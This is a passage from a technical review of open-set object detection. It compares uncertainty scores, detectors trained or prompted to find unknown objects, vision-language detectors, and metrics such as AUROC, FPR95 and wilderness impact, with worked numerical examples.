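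Sampling still beat the unmodified detectors in several cases. On VOC, BayesOD with the highest class score raised RetinaNet's AUROC from 0.818 to 0.844 and the share of correct detections kept from 31.8% to 41.8%. The Faster R-CNN ensemble raised that share by 6.3 percentage points over a single network, although its AUROC was only 0.005 higher. On COCO, the ensemble had almost no advantage.

Choosing the wrong score could cancel these gains. BayesOD with entropy did worse than ordinary RetinaNet on VOC, but on COCO it beat the other BayesOD version. On photographs in which a person held objects up to a robot, the ensemble of Faster R-CNNs reached an AUROC of 0.771 with entropy, below the 0.800 of a single network, while GMM-Det reached 0.896.

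BayesOD had the highest mAP on VOC images without held-out classes, 80.2, compared with 78.3 for GMM-Det and 76.4 for ordinary RetinaNet. Its repeated passes and box fusion may help with known objects, even though GMM-Det is better at rejecting unknown ones. On COCO, BayesOD's mAP was slightly lower than ordinary RetinaNet's.

These results don't show how dropout sampling compares with GMM-Det on Faster R-CNN. Miller and colleagues didn't test dropout on that detector because earlier work had found that it could make Faster R-CNN much worse. They also grouped the ensemble's boxes at an IoU of 0.8, whereas 0.95 with matching labels had worked best for SSD in their 2018 comparison, so better grouping might have narrowed the gap.

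RetinaNet uses sigmoid scores, so ranking its detections by highest class score is the same as ranking them by maximum logit. This ranking reached only 0.818 on VOC, while Faster R-CNN's highest softmax score reached 0.861. The detectors differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of the two scores, but it shows that keeping the logits' absolute size, which softmax discards, doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

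### Whether tighter clusters help

The anchor loss in GMM-Det mainly makes the logits easier to model. Without it, the mixtures could perform as well or slightly better, but they needed 14 Gaussians per class for Faster R-CNN and 11 for RetinaNet, instead of 5 or 6. AUROC also varied more with the number of Gaussians, by up to 4.1% compared with 1.6% with the anchor loss. Replacing each mixture with a single spherical Gaussian reduced performance considerably.

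*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) argues that tight feature clusters can be harmful. Ray trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with and without centre loss, which pulls the features of each class toward their average. The method measures Mahalanobis distance on features from an early layer, which responds to texture, and a late layer, which responds to the kind of object. A small network then combines this distance with entropy and similarity to the nearest class average.

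Average AUROC on three kinds of unfamiliar image was 0.948 without centre loss and 0.937 with it. Ray suggests that tight clusters distort the covariance matrix and leave less room for unfamiliar images to stand apart. But he trained the version without centre loss only once. Over five runs with centre loss, the average AUROC ranged from 0.921 to 0.945, with a standard deviation of 0.0085, so the difference between the two single runs could easily be due to chance.

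Ray's comparison with other methods is more informative, because it includes dropout sampling:

| Method | House numbers | Other object classes | Random noise | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 | 0.867 |
| Dropout sampling, 20 passes | 0.875 | 0.839 | 0.905 | 0.873 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.883 |
| Energy | 0.838 | 0.855 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
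| Mahalanobis, late features | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.856 | 0.679 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 | 0.897 |
| Ray's method, no centre loss | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

With a single pass, energy and nearest neighbours both had a higher average than dropout sampling, though dropout did better on house numbers. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance was by far the worst. Ray's version had an advantage because its small network trained on other house numbers and on random noise. The set of other object classes is therefore the fairest test, and his method led there too.

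### Comparing boxes of similar size

Mahalanobis distance can also do badly in detectors because the features inside a box depend on its size. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) illustrates this with invented distances. Small boxes on known objects have an average distance of 10 and large ones have an average of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. Unknown objects are 2 units further away in each group. A large unknown object therefore has a distance of about 2, so it looks far more familiar than a small known one at about 10. AUROC is 0.71 for all boxes together but 0.92 within each size.

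Their method, PLUM, compares each box only with boxes of known objects from the same group. There are eight groups, based on four size ranges and whether the box touches the edge of the image. PLUM first computes the Mahalanobis distance and adjusts it for any remaining effect of box size. It then calculates

u = (1 + number of reference boxes at least as unusual) / (number of reference boxes + 1)

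If one of 999 reference boxes is at least as unusual as the box being tested, u is 0.002. A giraffe that Faster R-CNN labelled as a horse with a score of 0.96 had this u, whereas a real horse had a u of 0.92. If the reference boxes are representative, a system that rejects boxes with a u below 0.05 should reject about 5% of known objects in every group. With one threshold for all boxes, the actual rejection rate ranged from almost zero to 20% across the groups on VOC, and up to 37% on BDD100K. PLUM narrowed these ranges to 0.8–7.5% on VOC and 2.6–5.8% on BDD100K.

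Unusually, PLUM also takes its features from the last layers of the backbone, before the parts of the detector that serve only the known classes. On VOC, the AUROC was 0.930 with these features and 0.650 with those just before the class scores, with the comparison by group used for both. Earlier layers may still contain features, such as trunk length, that later ones discard. Dropout in the classification branch of Faster R-CNN acts after much of this information is lost, which may be one reason it adds so little there.

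The next table gives AUROC for scores that use the same Faster R-CNN and boxes. The columns show the training data and the source of the unknown objects.

| Score | VOC, COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.832 | 0.814 | 0.759 | 0.771 |
| Energy | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.775 | 0.792 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.580 | 0.554 | 0.881 | 0.871 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.847 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.908 |
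| PLUM | 0.915 | 0.945 | 0.951 | 0.975 |

Energy was barely better than softmax here. PLUM needs no retraining or examples of unknown objects, and it had the highest AUROC in all four tests. But at the threshold that kept 95% of known detections on VOC, it accepted 44% of unknown detections from COCO, while softmax accepted 72%. PLUM also accepted a zebra that looked like a horse.

Some of PLUM's success comes from differences between the datasets. Lee and colleagues applied it to boxes of empty background, where a score that responds only to objects should have an AUROC of 0.5. It reached 0.735 when they compared background from VOC and OpenImages, so the score partly reflects which dataset an image came from. In the other three tests, it was within 0.06 of 0.5. The comparison includes neither dropout sampling nor ensembles.

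### Thirty-eight methods on moth photographs

Insects are a harder test, because unknown species can look almost identical to known ones. In *Open-Insect*, Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025) tested 38 ways to recognise photographs of moth species missing from a classifier's training data. They trained separate classifiers for north-eastern North America, western Europe and Central America. The unknown images showed other moths from around the same region, moths from Australia, and spiders and insects other than moths.

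| Score | N. America: local moths | Australian moths | Not moths | C. America: local moths | Australian moths | Not moths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.867 | 0.936 | 0.943 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 |
| Maximum logit | 0.738 | 0.794 | 0.914 | 0.865 | 0.879 | 0.916 |
| Energy | 0.728 | 0.782 | 0.910 | 0.853 | 0.867 | 0.918 |
| OpenMax | 0.700 | 0.759 | 0.638 | 0.819 | 0.827 | 0.866 |
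| Mahalanobis | 0.736 | 0.792 | 0.944 | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.921 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.643 | 0.690 | 0.703 | 0.809 | 0.818 | 0.883 |

Maximum softmax was the best of these scores on both sets of unknown moths in both regions. In North America, it scored 0.13 higher than the maximum logit on local moths, the opposite of what the cow and elephant example suggests. Mahalanobis distance did well only on animals that weren't moths, so its results depend heavily on whether the unknown objects are near or far.

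The nearest-neighbour score was very unstable. Over three training runs for North America, its AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.18 on local moths and 0.35 on non-moth animals. In some runs, AUROC was below 0.5, meaning that known species usually scored as less familiar than unknown ones. A single good result is therefore weak evidence for a distance score.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the softmax score relied on the background. On a subset of images, AUROC was 0.80 for the originals, 0.76 with the background hidden and 0.47 with the moth hidden, so the score depended on the moth. They also tested 197 photographs from an island in Panama, which showed 133 species outside the training list, 59 of them probably new to science. Scores that had done well on local moths generally flagged more of the Panamanian moths too.

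Training with photographs of other moth species helped in Central America, where there were fewer images of known species. With this training, the energy score reached 0.900 on local moths, compared with 0.853 when a general collection of unrelated photographs was used instead. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used other species to learn a separate boundary around each known one, and reached an average AUROC of 0.984 on the Central American data.

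None of the 38 methods was dropout sampling or a deep ensemble. The results also apply only to classification, because classifying the moth photographs doesn't require a detector to find the animal first.

### Accuracy on known classes and rejection of unknown ones

Vaze and colleagues found that networks that classify known classes more accurately also tend to separate unknown ones better. On several small datasets, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. For larger networks trained on ImageNet, it was 0.88 when the unknown classes were close to the known ones and 0.63 when they were more distant. Among networks of a single family, the correlation was at least 0.99.

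Some apparent progress in rejecting unknowns seems to have come from better training. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes, earlier papers reported an AUROC of 0.577 for maximum softmax, using networks trained for only 30 epochs. Vaze and colleagues trained for 600 epochs with better data augmentation and raised the AUROC to 0.827. Switching to the maximum logit added only 0.003. A leading specialised method reached 0.825 with similar improvements to its training.

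Differences in network accuracy also affect comparisons with sampling. In Ray's tests, the dropout network classified 93.0% of known images correctly, while the ordinary network classified 87.1% correctly. Dropout sampling's small advantage over softmax (0.873 to 0.867) may therefore come from a better-trained network rather than from the 20 passes.

Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate networks are also better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. But a network that is calibrated on known classes can still be highly confident on unknown objects. Vaze and colleagues also note that the correlation seems less clear at very high accuracy.

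Later evidence is mixed. With maximum softmax in *Open-Insect*, a network pretrained on images of many species had higher accuracy than the same design pretrained on ImageNet (91.1% compared with 83.6%) and higher AUROC on local moths (0.902 compared with 0.850). But *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) argues that better features don't solve the problem of near unknowns. On photographs of birds, a classifier built on DINOv2 accepted 16.3% of unknown species as known, and 44.2% of those with a confidence of at least 0.9. If both figures use the same threshold, at most about 37% of the unknown birds had a confidence that high.

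The correlation between accuracy on known classes and open-set performance is least certain for object detectors. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested models that recognise classes from their written names, and found that the correlation appeared to hold for classifiers but that detectors showed no clear relationship. Miller and colleagues' results also go against it. Ordinary RetinaNet had a higher mAP on known classes than ordinary Faster R-CNN, 76.4 to 74.1 on VOC and 55.0 to 52.3 on COCO, but was worse at separating open-set errors on both datasets. GMM-Det slightly lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP on VOC, to 73.0, but raised its AUROC from 0.874 to 0.931. mAP also measures how well a detector finds and outlines objects, so it can rise even if the detector gets no better at telling a cow from an elephant.

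## Detectors trained or prompted to find unknown objects

An uncertainty test can't flag an unknown object if the detector never draws a box around it. Running the network repeatedly can produce some extra boxes, but the network has still learned to treat everything outside the known classes as background. Some researchers change the training so the detector handles unknown objects better, and others replace the fixed classes with a list of names that the user can edit.

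### Training on stand-ins for unknown objects

A developer without labelled elephants can still invent examples that lie outside the known classes and train the detector to be unsure about them. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, invent lists of features instead of pictures, because pictures are harder to generate. Their method, virtual outlier synthesis, runs during training:

1. Collect the features of recent labelled objects from the layer just before the class scores.
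2. Fit a bell curve to each class, with its own average and a covariance matrix that all classes share.
3. Draw random points from each curve and keep only those whose probability density is below a small limit. These points are the stand-ins.
4. Train the detector to give labelled objects low energy and stand-ins high energy.

Suppose the network has two independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 among cows. With a density limit of 0.0018, VOS keeps only the roughly one in 90 sampled points that lie at least 3 units from the cow average, forming a ring around it.

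The fourth step converts the energy E into a value between 0 and 1:

g = 1 / (1 + exp(φ(E)))

Here φ is a small learned network, and g estimates the probability that the object belongs to a known class. Training adds −ln g to the detector's usual loss for each labelled object and −ln(1 − g) for each stand-in. At test time, the system rejects detections with a low g.

This training can raise the energy without changing the softmax scores. If φ(E) is simply E, the elephant's logits of (5, 2, 1) give an energy of −5.07 and g = 0.99. Lowering all three logits by 7 raises the energy to 1.93 and reduces g to 0.13, but the softmax score for cow stays at 0.936.

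Du and colleagues compared VOS with the energy score of an ordinary Faster R-CNN. "Accepted" is the percentage of unknown detections that are accepted as known when the threshold keeps 95% of known ones.

| Training data | Method | COCO unknowns: accepted | AUROC | OpenImages unknowns: accepted | AUROC | mAP, known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Energy | 56.9 | 0.837 | 58.7 | 0.830 | 48.7 |
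| VOC | VOS | 47.5 | 0.887 | 51.3 | 0.852 | 48.9 |
| BDD100K | Energy | 60.1 | 0.775 | 55.0 | 0.796 | 31.2 |
| BDD100K | VOS | 44.3 | 0.869 | 35.5 | 0.885 | 31.3 |

VOS improved every figure without lowering mAP. Training on generated pictures did worse, accepting 60.9% of the COCO unknowns for the VOC detector. On driving scenes, CSI, an existing method, came close to VOS, accepting 47.1% and 37.1% of the unknowns in the two test sets. PLUM, which compares boxes of similar size and does not retrain the detector, later reached a higher AUROC on all four pairings in its own paper's tests.

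The method assumes that unknown objects fall in the sparse areas around the known classes. If an elephant has much the same features as a cow, it falls among the cows, where the detector is trained to give low energy. The stand-ins contain only features that the network already computes, so training on them can't make it detect a trunk.

*SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) makes its stand-ins for unknown objects from photographs of known ones. It changes each pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction increases the detector's loss. It then trains a separate three-layer network to tell the altered objects from the originals, using features from four layers of the detector's backbone. The detector stays frozen, so its accuracy on known classes can't change.

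For a detector trained on VOC, SAFE accepted 17.7% of the OpenImages unknowns, compared with 48.3% for the best version of VOS. That is a large gain, although the benchmark doesn't count the many images in which the detector finds no box. It is less clear why SAFE works, since an elephant in a clean photograph has no altered pixels. Wilson and colleagues argue that both altered and unfamiliar objects cause abnormally strong responses in the layers they monitor. A network trained to detect unusual pixel patterns might also respond to differences between photo collections, as Lee and colleagues found for PLUM.

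VOS and SAFE rely on uncertainty estimation to score boxes that the detector has already returned. Neither directly trains the detector to box an unknown object, such as an elephant, that it would otherwise ignore.

### Finding any object, then asking whether it is known

To detect objects it would otherwise ignore, a detector has to learn what objects in general look like. Joseph and colleagues' open-world detector, ORE, learns this from unlabelled objects in the background of its training images. Faster R-CNN's proposal stage scores each region by how likely it is to contain an object. ORE takes the highest-scoring regions that don't overlap a labelled object and trains the detector to classify them as unknown. An unlabelled laptop on a dining table can then serve as an example of an unknown object instead of background.

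At test time, ORE also determines which of two Weibull distributions better fits the energy of each detection. One is fitted to the energies of known objects and the other to those of unknown objects. Fitting these distributions requires a validation set with labelled unknowns.

The weak point is that the examples come from a proposal stage trained on known classes. It gives high scores to things that resemble those classes, and some of the regions it picks will be shadows or clutter. Sarkar, Chudasama and colleagues (2024) report in *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* that this kind of object score tends to overfit the training classes. In their comparison, dropout sampling did better than ORE. With 20 unknown classes in the test images, average precision for the "unknown" label was 5.1 for dropout sampling and 2.6 for ORE. With 60 unknown classes, it was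 1.3 and 0.5.

Zohar, Wang and Yeung avoid pseudo-labels in PROB (2023). They fit a single bell curve to the features of all labelled objects, whatever their class, and compute

objectness = exp(−d)

where d is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average object. PROB multiplies this by the class probabilities, which now only have to answer what the region shows if it does contain an object. Suppose an elephant has an objectness of 0.9 and class probabilities of 0.2 for cow and 0.8 for unknown. The unknown label gets 0.72. A patch of grass with the same class probabilities but an objectness of 0.05 gets only 0.04, so the system can ignore it.

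*From Open Vocabulary to Open World* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) compares such detectors on two tests. In the first, the 20 VOC classes are known and the other 60 COCO classes are unknown. The second uses nuScenes driving scenes. The detector first learns only vehicles, so pedestrians and other road users are unknown. Unknown recall is the percentage of unknown objects that the detector finds and labels as unknown. EO-OWOD is a later detector that tries to separate objectness from class information. The last two rows show detectors that take class names as input.

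| Detector | VOC and COCO: unknown recall | mAP, known | Open-set errors | nuScenes: unknown recall | mAP, known | Open-set errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 4.9 | 56.0 | 10,459 | – | – | – |
| PROB | 19.4 | 59.5 | 5,195 | 0.5 | 25.1 | 2,897 |
| EO-OWOD | 24.6 | 61.3 | 4,148 | 1.4 | 22.4 | 223 |
| YOLO-World, with "object" in its list | 16.6 | 71.9 | 9,070 | 2.1 | 21.8 | 12,316 |
| Li, Xiang and colleagues | 73.5 | 72.1 | 1,038 | 45.5 | 28.1 | 1,724 |

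PROB found about four times as many unknown objects as ORE on the first test, and its mAP on known classes was also higher. But in the driving scenes, it found only one in 200 unknown objects. All these methods assume that unknown objects share general features with known ones. A detector trained only on vehicles probably learns a concept of "object" close to "vehicle", which doesn't cover pedestrians. EO-OWOD made only 223 open-set errors, but its unknown recall was 1.4%. Li, Xiang and colleagues warn that error counts can mislead when a detector makes very few predictions.

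#### One decision for all the boxes on an object

To stop neighbouring boxes on one object from getting contradictory labels, Tang and colleagues developed OCSI-Net. It builds on OpenDet, the detector from *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection*, which keeps the features of each known class close together and learns a separate probability that a box is unknown. OCSI-Net then makes one decision for each group of overlapping boxes:

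1. Link every pair of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.6, and treat each connected set as one group.
2. Cut out the part of the image that the group covers and blank out everything around it.
3. Pass the cut-out through DINOv3, an image network pretrained on a very large collection of photographs, and a small classifier for the known classes.
4. Rescale the logits to a fixed length and compute r = ln Σ exp(z(c)). The group is unknown if r is below a threshold.
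5. Remove known-class labels from unknown groups, and unknown labels from known groups.

Suppose two boxes on an elephant are labeled "cow" and a third is labeled "unknown". If r is low, the system keeps only the unknown box. If r is high, it deletes the unknown box, which has the only correct label, and keeps the two cow boxes, which are open-set errors. If all three boxes are labeled "cow" and r is low, the system deletes all three, and the elephant isn't flagged because the last step doesn't create new labels.

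The score r is the negative energy of the rescaled logits. Tang and colleagues expect an unknown object to produce weak responses for every known class, but rescaling removes the overall strength of the responses. For example, logits of (6, −3, −3) and (2, −1, −1) become identical. The score then depends only on how strongly the responses favour one class over the others, so it behaves more like an entropy score than like the ordinary energy. An unknown object that resembles only one known class, such as an elephant that resembles only a cow, could still be accepted as known.

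During training, OCSI-Net also multiplies the loss for the unknown probability by 2.2 for boxes whose IoU with a labelled object is between 0.3 and 0.6, because the labels of these partly aligned boxes are the most likely to flip.

The tests follow Hosoya and colleagues in limiting unknown objects to one broad category that the user chooses. A detector for animals, for example, should flag an unfamiliar animal but can ignore an unfamiliar chair. Tang and colleagues report average precision for unknown objects, which, unlike recall, penalises false flags.

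| Detector | Animals: known | Unknown | Vehicles: known | Unknown | Birds: known | Unknown | Traffic signs: known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 37.6 | 15.6 | 33.7 | 0.3 | 53.2 | 19.8 | 41.2 | 0.4 |
| Dropout sampling | 41.1 | 15.0 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 61.5 | 21.5 | 50.4 | 5.1 |
| VOS | 39.5 | 16.0 | 40.9 | 9.1 | 59.4 | 8.7 | 49.1 | 4.7 |
| Faster R-CNN baseline | 37.8 | 35.3 | 39.9 | 17.0 | 62.2 | 24.2 | 50.0 | 3.1 |
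| OpenDet | 36.9 | 33.0 | 38.7 | 14.4 | 63.3 | 27.0 | 51.8 | 9.9 |
| OCSI-Net | 42.2 | 38.6 | 42.5 | 19.8 | 63.4 | 40.5 | 51.3 | 13.0 |

OCSI-Net is the best of these at finding unknown objects in all four categories, and it loses little or no performance on known classes. But the Faster R-CNN baseline beats ORE, dropout sampling and VOS on unknown animals, vehicles and birds, by a factor of two on animals. VOS does particularly badly on birds, where the unknown species look much like the known ones. This is to be expected if the unknown species' features fall inside the ring.

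In the tests on birds, OpenDet averages 27.0 on unknown species. OCSI-Net's change to the training weights raises this to 35.3, and adding its group decision raises it to 40.5. If an older network, ResNet-50, replaces DINOv3 in the group decision, the average is only 36.1. Most of the group decision's benefit therefore depends on DINOv3's stronger pretrained features. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that DINOv3's pretraining data may have included the unknown species, though without labels.

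Grouping has the same weakness here as in dropout sampling. In a crowded scene, a chain of overlapping boxes can join a cow and an elephant into one group, and a wrong decision about the group then applies to both.

### Detectors that take a list of class names

A vision-language detector learns from pictures paired with text. It turns each image region and each class name into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and labels each region with the class name whose embedding is most similar. To detect elephants, a user can add "elephant" to the class names without retraining the detector.

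An object is unknown to these detectors if its class is not on the list of class names they are given. An elephant can therefore be unknown even if the training data contained thousands of captioned elephants. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* tests how seven detectors handle such objects by running each detector twice on every COCO image, first with all 80 class names and then with only the names of classes that are absent from the image. Every detection in the second run is an open-set error.

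The detectors made between 112,923 and 1,485,600 such errors on 4,952 images. The larger number is exactly 300 per image, which suggests that two of the detectors returned as many boxes as allowed. These counts were made without a confidence threshold, so they matter less than whether a score can separate the errors from correct detections. At a threshold that kept 95% of the correct detections, at most 22% of the accepted boxes were correct. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of the accepted boxes correct kept less than half of the correct detections, even for the best detector. The test is deliberately harsh because it removes the right name for every labelled object.

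No uncertainty score was reliably best. Entropy was slightly better than the highest softmax score for the detector ViLD, but for RegionCLIP it was far worse than either the softmax score or plain similarity.

#### Longer lists and made-up names

Listing every noun may not fix errors caused by missing names. When the same study added more and more related names to the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using classifiers rather than detectors, both accuracy on known classes and separation of unknown ones got worse, because each extra name is another chance for a wrong match.

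Another remedy is to add meaningless names such as "braxl" and discard any box that matches one. With 100 random words, OV-DETR's open-set errors fell from 1,485,600 to 239,118, but its correct detections also fell, from 15,818 to 13,433. ViLD got worse at separating errors from correct detections. Random embeddings can also replace the words. With 100 of them, the detector Detic made no open-set errors but found only 371 known objects in the whole test set.

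Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf (2026), in *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors*, found one cause of these errors in the design of some detectors. When they asked Grounding DINO to find a tractor in a picture of a golden retriever, it confidently labelled the dog as a tractor. Grounding DINO mixes text and image features early, giving each part of the image a weighted blend of the words in the prompt. The weights have to add up to 1, so if "tractor" is the only word, it gets all the weight and is mixed into the dog's features. This is the softmax problem again, since the network has no way to reject every word. Adding more absent classes doesn't help, because the dog is still matched to one of them.

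Their remedy is to add neutral tokens, called attention sinks, to the prompt and discard any box that matches one. This needs no training. The table gives average precision on LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 classes, first with no limit on false detections and then with at most 0.05 false boxes for each class that is in the prompt but absent from the image.

| Detector | No limit | Limit of 0.05 | Limit of 0.05, with sinks |
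|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (small) | 39.6 | 9.8 | 15.2 |
| MM-Grounding DINO (small) | 40.7 | 14.8 | 30.6 |
| LLMDet (medium) | 46.6 | 12.5 | 34.9 |
| OV-DINO | 34.9 | 31.6 | – |

OV-DINO keeps text and image features apart until the final comparison, and the limit hardly affects it. Ordinary benchmarks don't show the difference because nearly every image contains at least one prompted class. Even with the limit of 0.05, prompting for 1,000 absent classes one at a time would produce about 50 false boxes per image.

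Most errors that remain with attention sinks are on near unknowns, such as a Labrador labelled as a cocker spaniel. Because the sinks work by discarding boxes, the dog in the tractor picture disappears from the output instead of appearing as unknown.

#### Giving unknown objects a place in the list

According to Li, Xiang and colleagues, detectors that take a list of class names tend to mislabel unknown objects that resemble the known classes (near unknowns) and miss those that don't (far unknowns). Adding the word "object" to the list should catch the missed ones, but YOLO-World found only 16.6% of unknown objects this way in the earlier table. "Object" also describes cows and horses, so it competes with the known class names for the same objects. They therefore subtract a multiple of the average known-class embedding from the embedding of "object". The result should match objects that are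 unlike the known classes.

For near unknowns, a small extra network for each known class is trained to pull the features of that class's members toward fixed points, called anchors. A box labelled cow whose features are far from every anchor is relabelled unknown. This distance test is much like those used on ordinary detectors.

An ablation on nuScenes tested the unknown embedding and the distance test separately. Tuning the class embeddings and adding the unknown embedding raised unknown recall from 2.1% to 24.5%, but open-set errors also rose, from 12,316 to 18,241. The tuned embeddings with the distance test, using the plain word "object" in place of the unknown embedding, reached 28.8% recall with 1,653 errors. Combining all three reached 45.5% with 1,724 errors. The distance test therefore reduced how often the detector mislabelled unknown objects, and the unknown embedding mainly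 helped it find more of them.

Subtracting the known classes assumes that the result points toward whatever else might appear, but nothing about language guarantees this. Unknown recall also does not fall when a detector places boxes on clutter.

#### Low variance as a sign of an unknown object

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CODE*, build a different uncertainty signal into a detector of this kind. They average the image embeddings of each known class to get a typical cow, a typical horse and so on, then measure how similar a new region is to each. CODE takes the three highest similarities and calculates their mean m and variance v. It raises the logit for "unknown" by an amount proportional to

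exp(−100 v) × (m − 0.25)

The first factor cannot go below 0.1 or above 1, and the second counts as zero if m is below 0.25.

Suppose a cow has similarities of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.45. The variance is 0.036, the first factor drops to its minimum of 0.1, and the product is 0.03. An elephant with similarities of 0.55, 0.52 and 0.50 has a variance of only 0.0006 and a product of 0.26, so it gets almost eight times the cow's boost. A patch of grass with similarities near 0.2 gets no boost.

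In CODE, low variance points to an unknown object, whereas dropout sampling looks for high variance. Dropout sampling compares the scores for one class over many passes, while CODE compares the similarities to several classes in one pass. Low variance in CODE means that the region resembles several classes about equally, which is closer to high entropy. Low variance therefore doesn't distinguish an elephant from an ambiguous speck that might be a cow, a horse or a sheep. An elephant that resembles only a cow gets the same small boost as a cow.

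CODE also changes how much a strong match with a known class lowers a region's unknown score. The usual method multiplies the unknown score by 1 − s₁, where s₁ is the highest softmax score. CODE multiplies it by 1 − s₁(s₁ − s₂), where s₂ is the second highest. If a region scores 0.50 for cow and 0.45 for horse, the factor is 0.975 instead of 0.50, so the region keeps nearly all of its unknown score.

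Xu and colleagues tested CODE on underwater, aerial, video-game, X-ray and surgical images. With the larger of two backbones, CODE averaged 21.7 mAP on unknown classes and 40.8 on known ones, compared with 19.1 and 38.5 for the best earlier method. On the VOC and COCO test in the earlier table, CODE reached 86.0% unknown recall and 70.0 known-class mAP. Xu and colleagues give that result less weight because the pretrained model may have seen these common classes.

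The evidence for the variance signal itself comes mainly from the surgical images, where replacing the variance with the entropy of the known-class logits lowered unknown mAP from 25.7 to 17.0. Removing the whole boost lowered it to 2.3, but this drop exaggerates the boost's value, because the detector scored 17.0 before Xu and colleagues added either the boost or the new factor. The new factor evidently lowers unknown mAP when used without the boost.

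CODE did worse than the earlier method on the video-game images, where the known classes look so alike that their average embeddings have a mean cosine similarity of 0.82. Known objects there also resemble several classes, so low variance no longer distinguishes unknown objects from known ones. The method also needs a fair number of labelled examples. On the underwater images, known-class mAP was 35.3 with 10 examples per class and 62.5 with 50.

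CODE adds less than 5% to the running time, far less than repeated passes would. None of these studies of prompted detectors tested dropout sampling, so it is still unknown whether disagreement between passes would flag an unknown object that resembles only one known class, such as an elephant that resembles only a cow.

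## Metrics for detection with unknown objects

A detector can rank first on one of the metrics in the preceding sections and last on another, because the metrics measure different things. Some measure how well an uncertainty score separates known objects from unknown ones. Others measure how much unknown objects worsen results on the known classes, or how many unknown objects the detector finds.

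A single invented example can illustrate all of these metrics. A detector runs on images with 100 known objects and no unknown ones, and returns 80 correct and 20 false detections. It then runs on images with 200 labelled unknown objects, such as elephants. An uncertainty test correctly flags 30 of these as unknown. Another 25 each get one known-class label that the test accepts, which gives 25 open-set errors. The detector returns no box for the other 145. The system also raises 20 false flags, 4 on known objects that the detector had labelled correctly and 16 on background.

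### Separating known objects from unknown ones

Before the uncertainty test, the detector had 84 correct detections of known objects and 55 boxes on unknown objects. The test accepted 80 of the 84 and 25 of the 55:

true positive rate = accepted known detections / all known detections = 80/84 = 95%

false positive rate = accepted unknown detections / all unknown detections = 25/55 = 45%

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a threshold that keeps 95% of known detections, and lower values are better. Segmentation studies often use the same name but reverse the roles of known and unknown.

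AUROC covers all thresholds, so a result at one threshold only loosely constrains it. In the example, AUROC could be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.98, and would be about 0.90 if both groups' uncertainties followed normal distributions with equal variance. AUROC and FPR95 can also rank scores in opposite orders. In one test by Montoya and colleagues, the maximum softmax score had a better AUROC than energy (0.800 versus 0.724) but a worse FPR95 (77.7% versus 64.4%).

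Neither metric counts the 145 ignored objects. A detector that boxed only 2 of the 200 unknown objects, and whose test rejected both, would have a perfect FPR95 of 0.

The usual benchmark for these metrics counts every detection on the known-class images as correct and every detection on the other images as an error, without checking boxes against labelled objects. A box on a shadow can therefore count as correct or as an error, depending on the image. *OSR-ViT* (Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2024) instead matches each box to the labels, sorts the boxes into known objects, unknown objects and background, and calculates a separate AUROC for several pairs of groups, including unknown objects against background. These scores can show, for example, that a system separates unknown elephants from known cows but not from bushes in the background.

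Across the methods and detectors that Montoya and colleagues tested, AUROC and FPR95 correlated moderately (0.56 to 0.70 in magnitude) with most metrics based on labelled unknown objects. Neither correlated with unknown precision, the share of flags that are on unknown objects.

### Harm to the known classes

In the example, precision on the images without unknown objects is 80/100 = 0.80. Adding the other images brings 25 more false detections, and precision falls to 80/125 = 0.64. Dhamija and colleagues introduced wilderness impact to measure this drop:

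wilderness impact = precision without unknowns / precision with unknowns − 1 = 0.80/0.64 − 1 = 0.25

If TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false ones on the images without unknowns, and E the number of open-set errors, this simplifies to

wilderness impact = E / (TP + FP) = 25/100 = 0.25

Some papers multiply the result by 100 and would print 25.

Wilderness impact can improve when a detector gets worse, because extra false detections on background make the denominator of the simplified formula larger. If the detector returned 100 more boxes on shadows and found the same known objects, wilderness impact would fall from 0.25 to 25/200 = 0.125. This score is twice as good, although precision without unknowns would have dropped from 0.80 to 0.40.

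Absolute open-set error is simply E, which is 25 here. It depends on the size of the test set, so Montoya and colleagues divide it by the number of labelled unknown objects:

normalised open-set error = E / labelled unknown objects = 25/200 = 12.5%

Absolute open-set error and wilderness impact both depend on the number of test images with unknown objects, even with the same detector. When Sarkar and colleagues used four times as many of these images, Faster R-CNN's absolute open-set error rose from 12,409 to 48,618, and its wilderness impact rose from 16.1 to 32.9. By the formula, wilderness impact should also have nearly quadrupled, because the added images contained no known classes, so the published values may not follow the formula exactly.

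Papers also differ on whether to count boxes or objects. If the detector labelled each of the 25 elephants once as a cow and once as a horse, there would be 50 wrong boxes but only 25 mislabelled objects.

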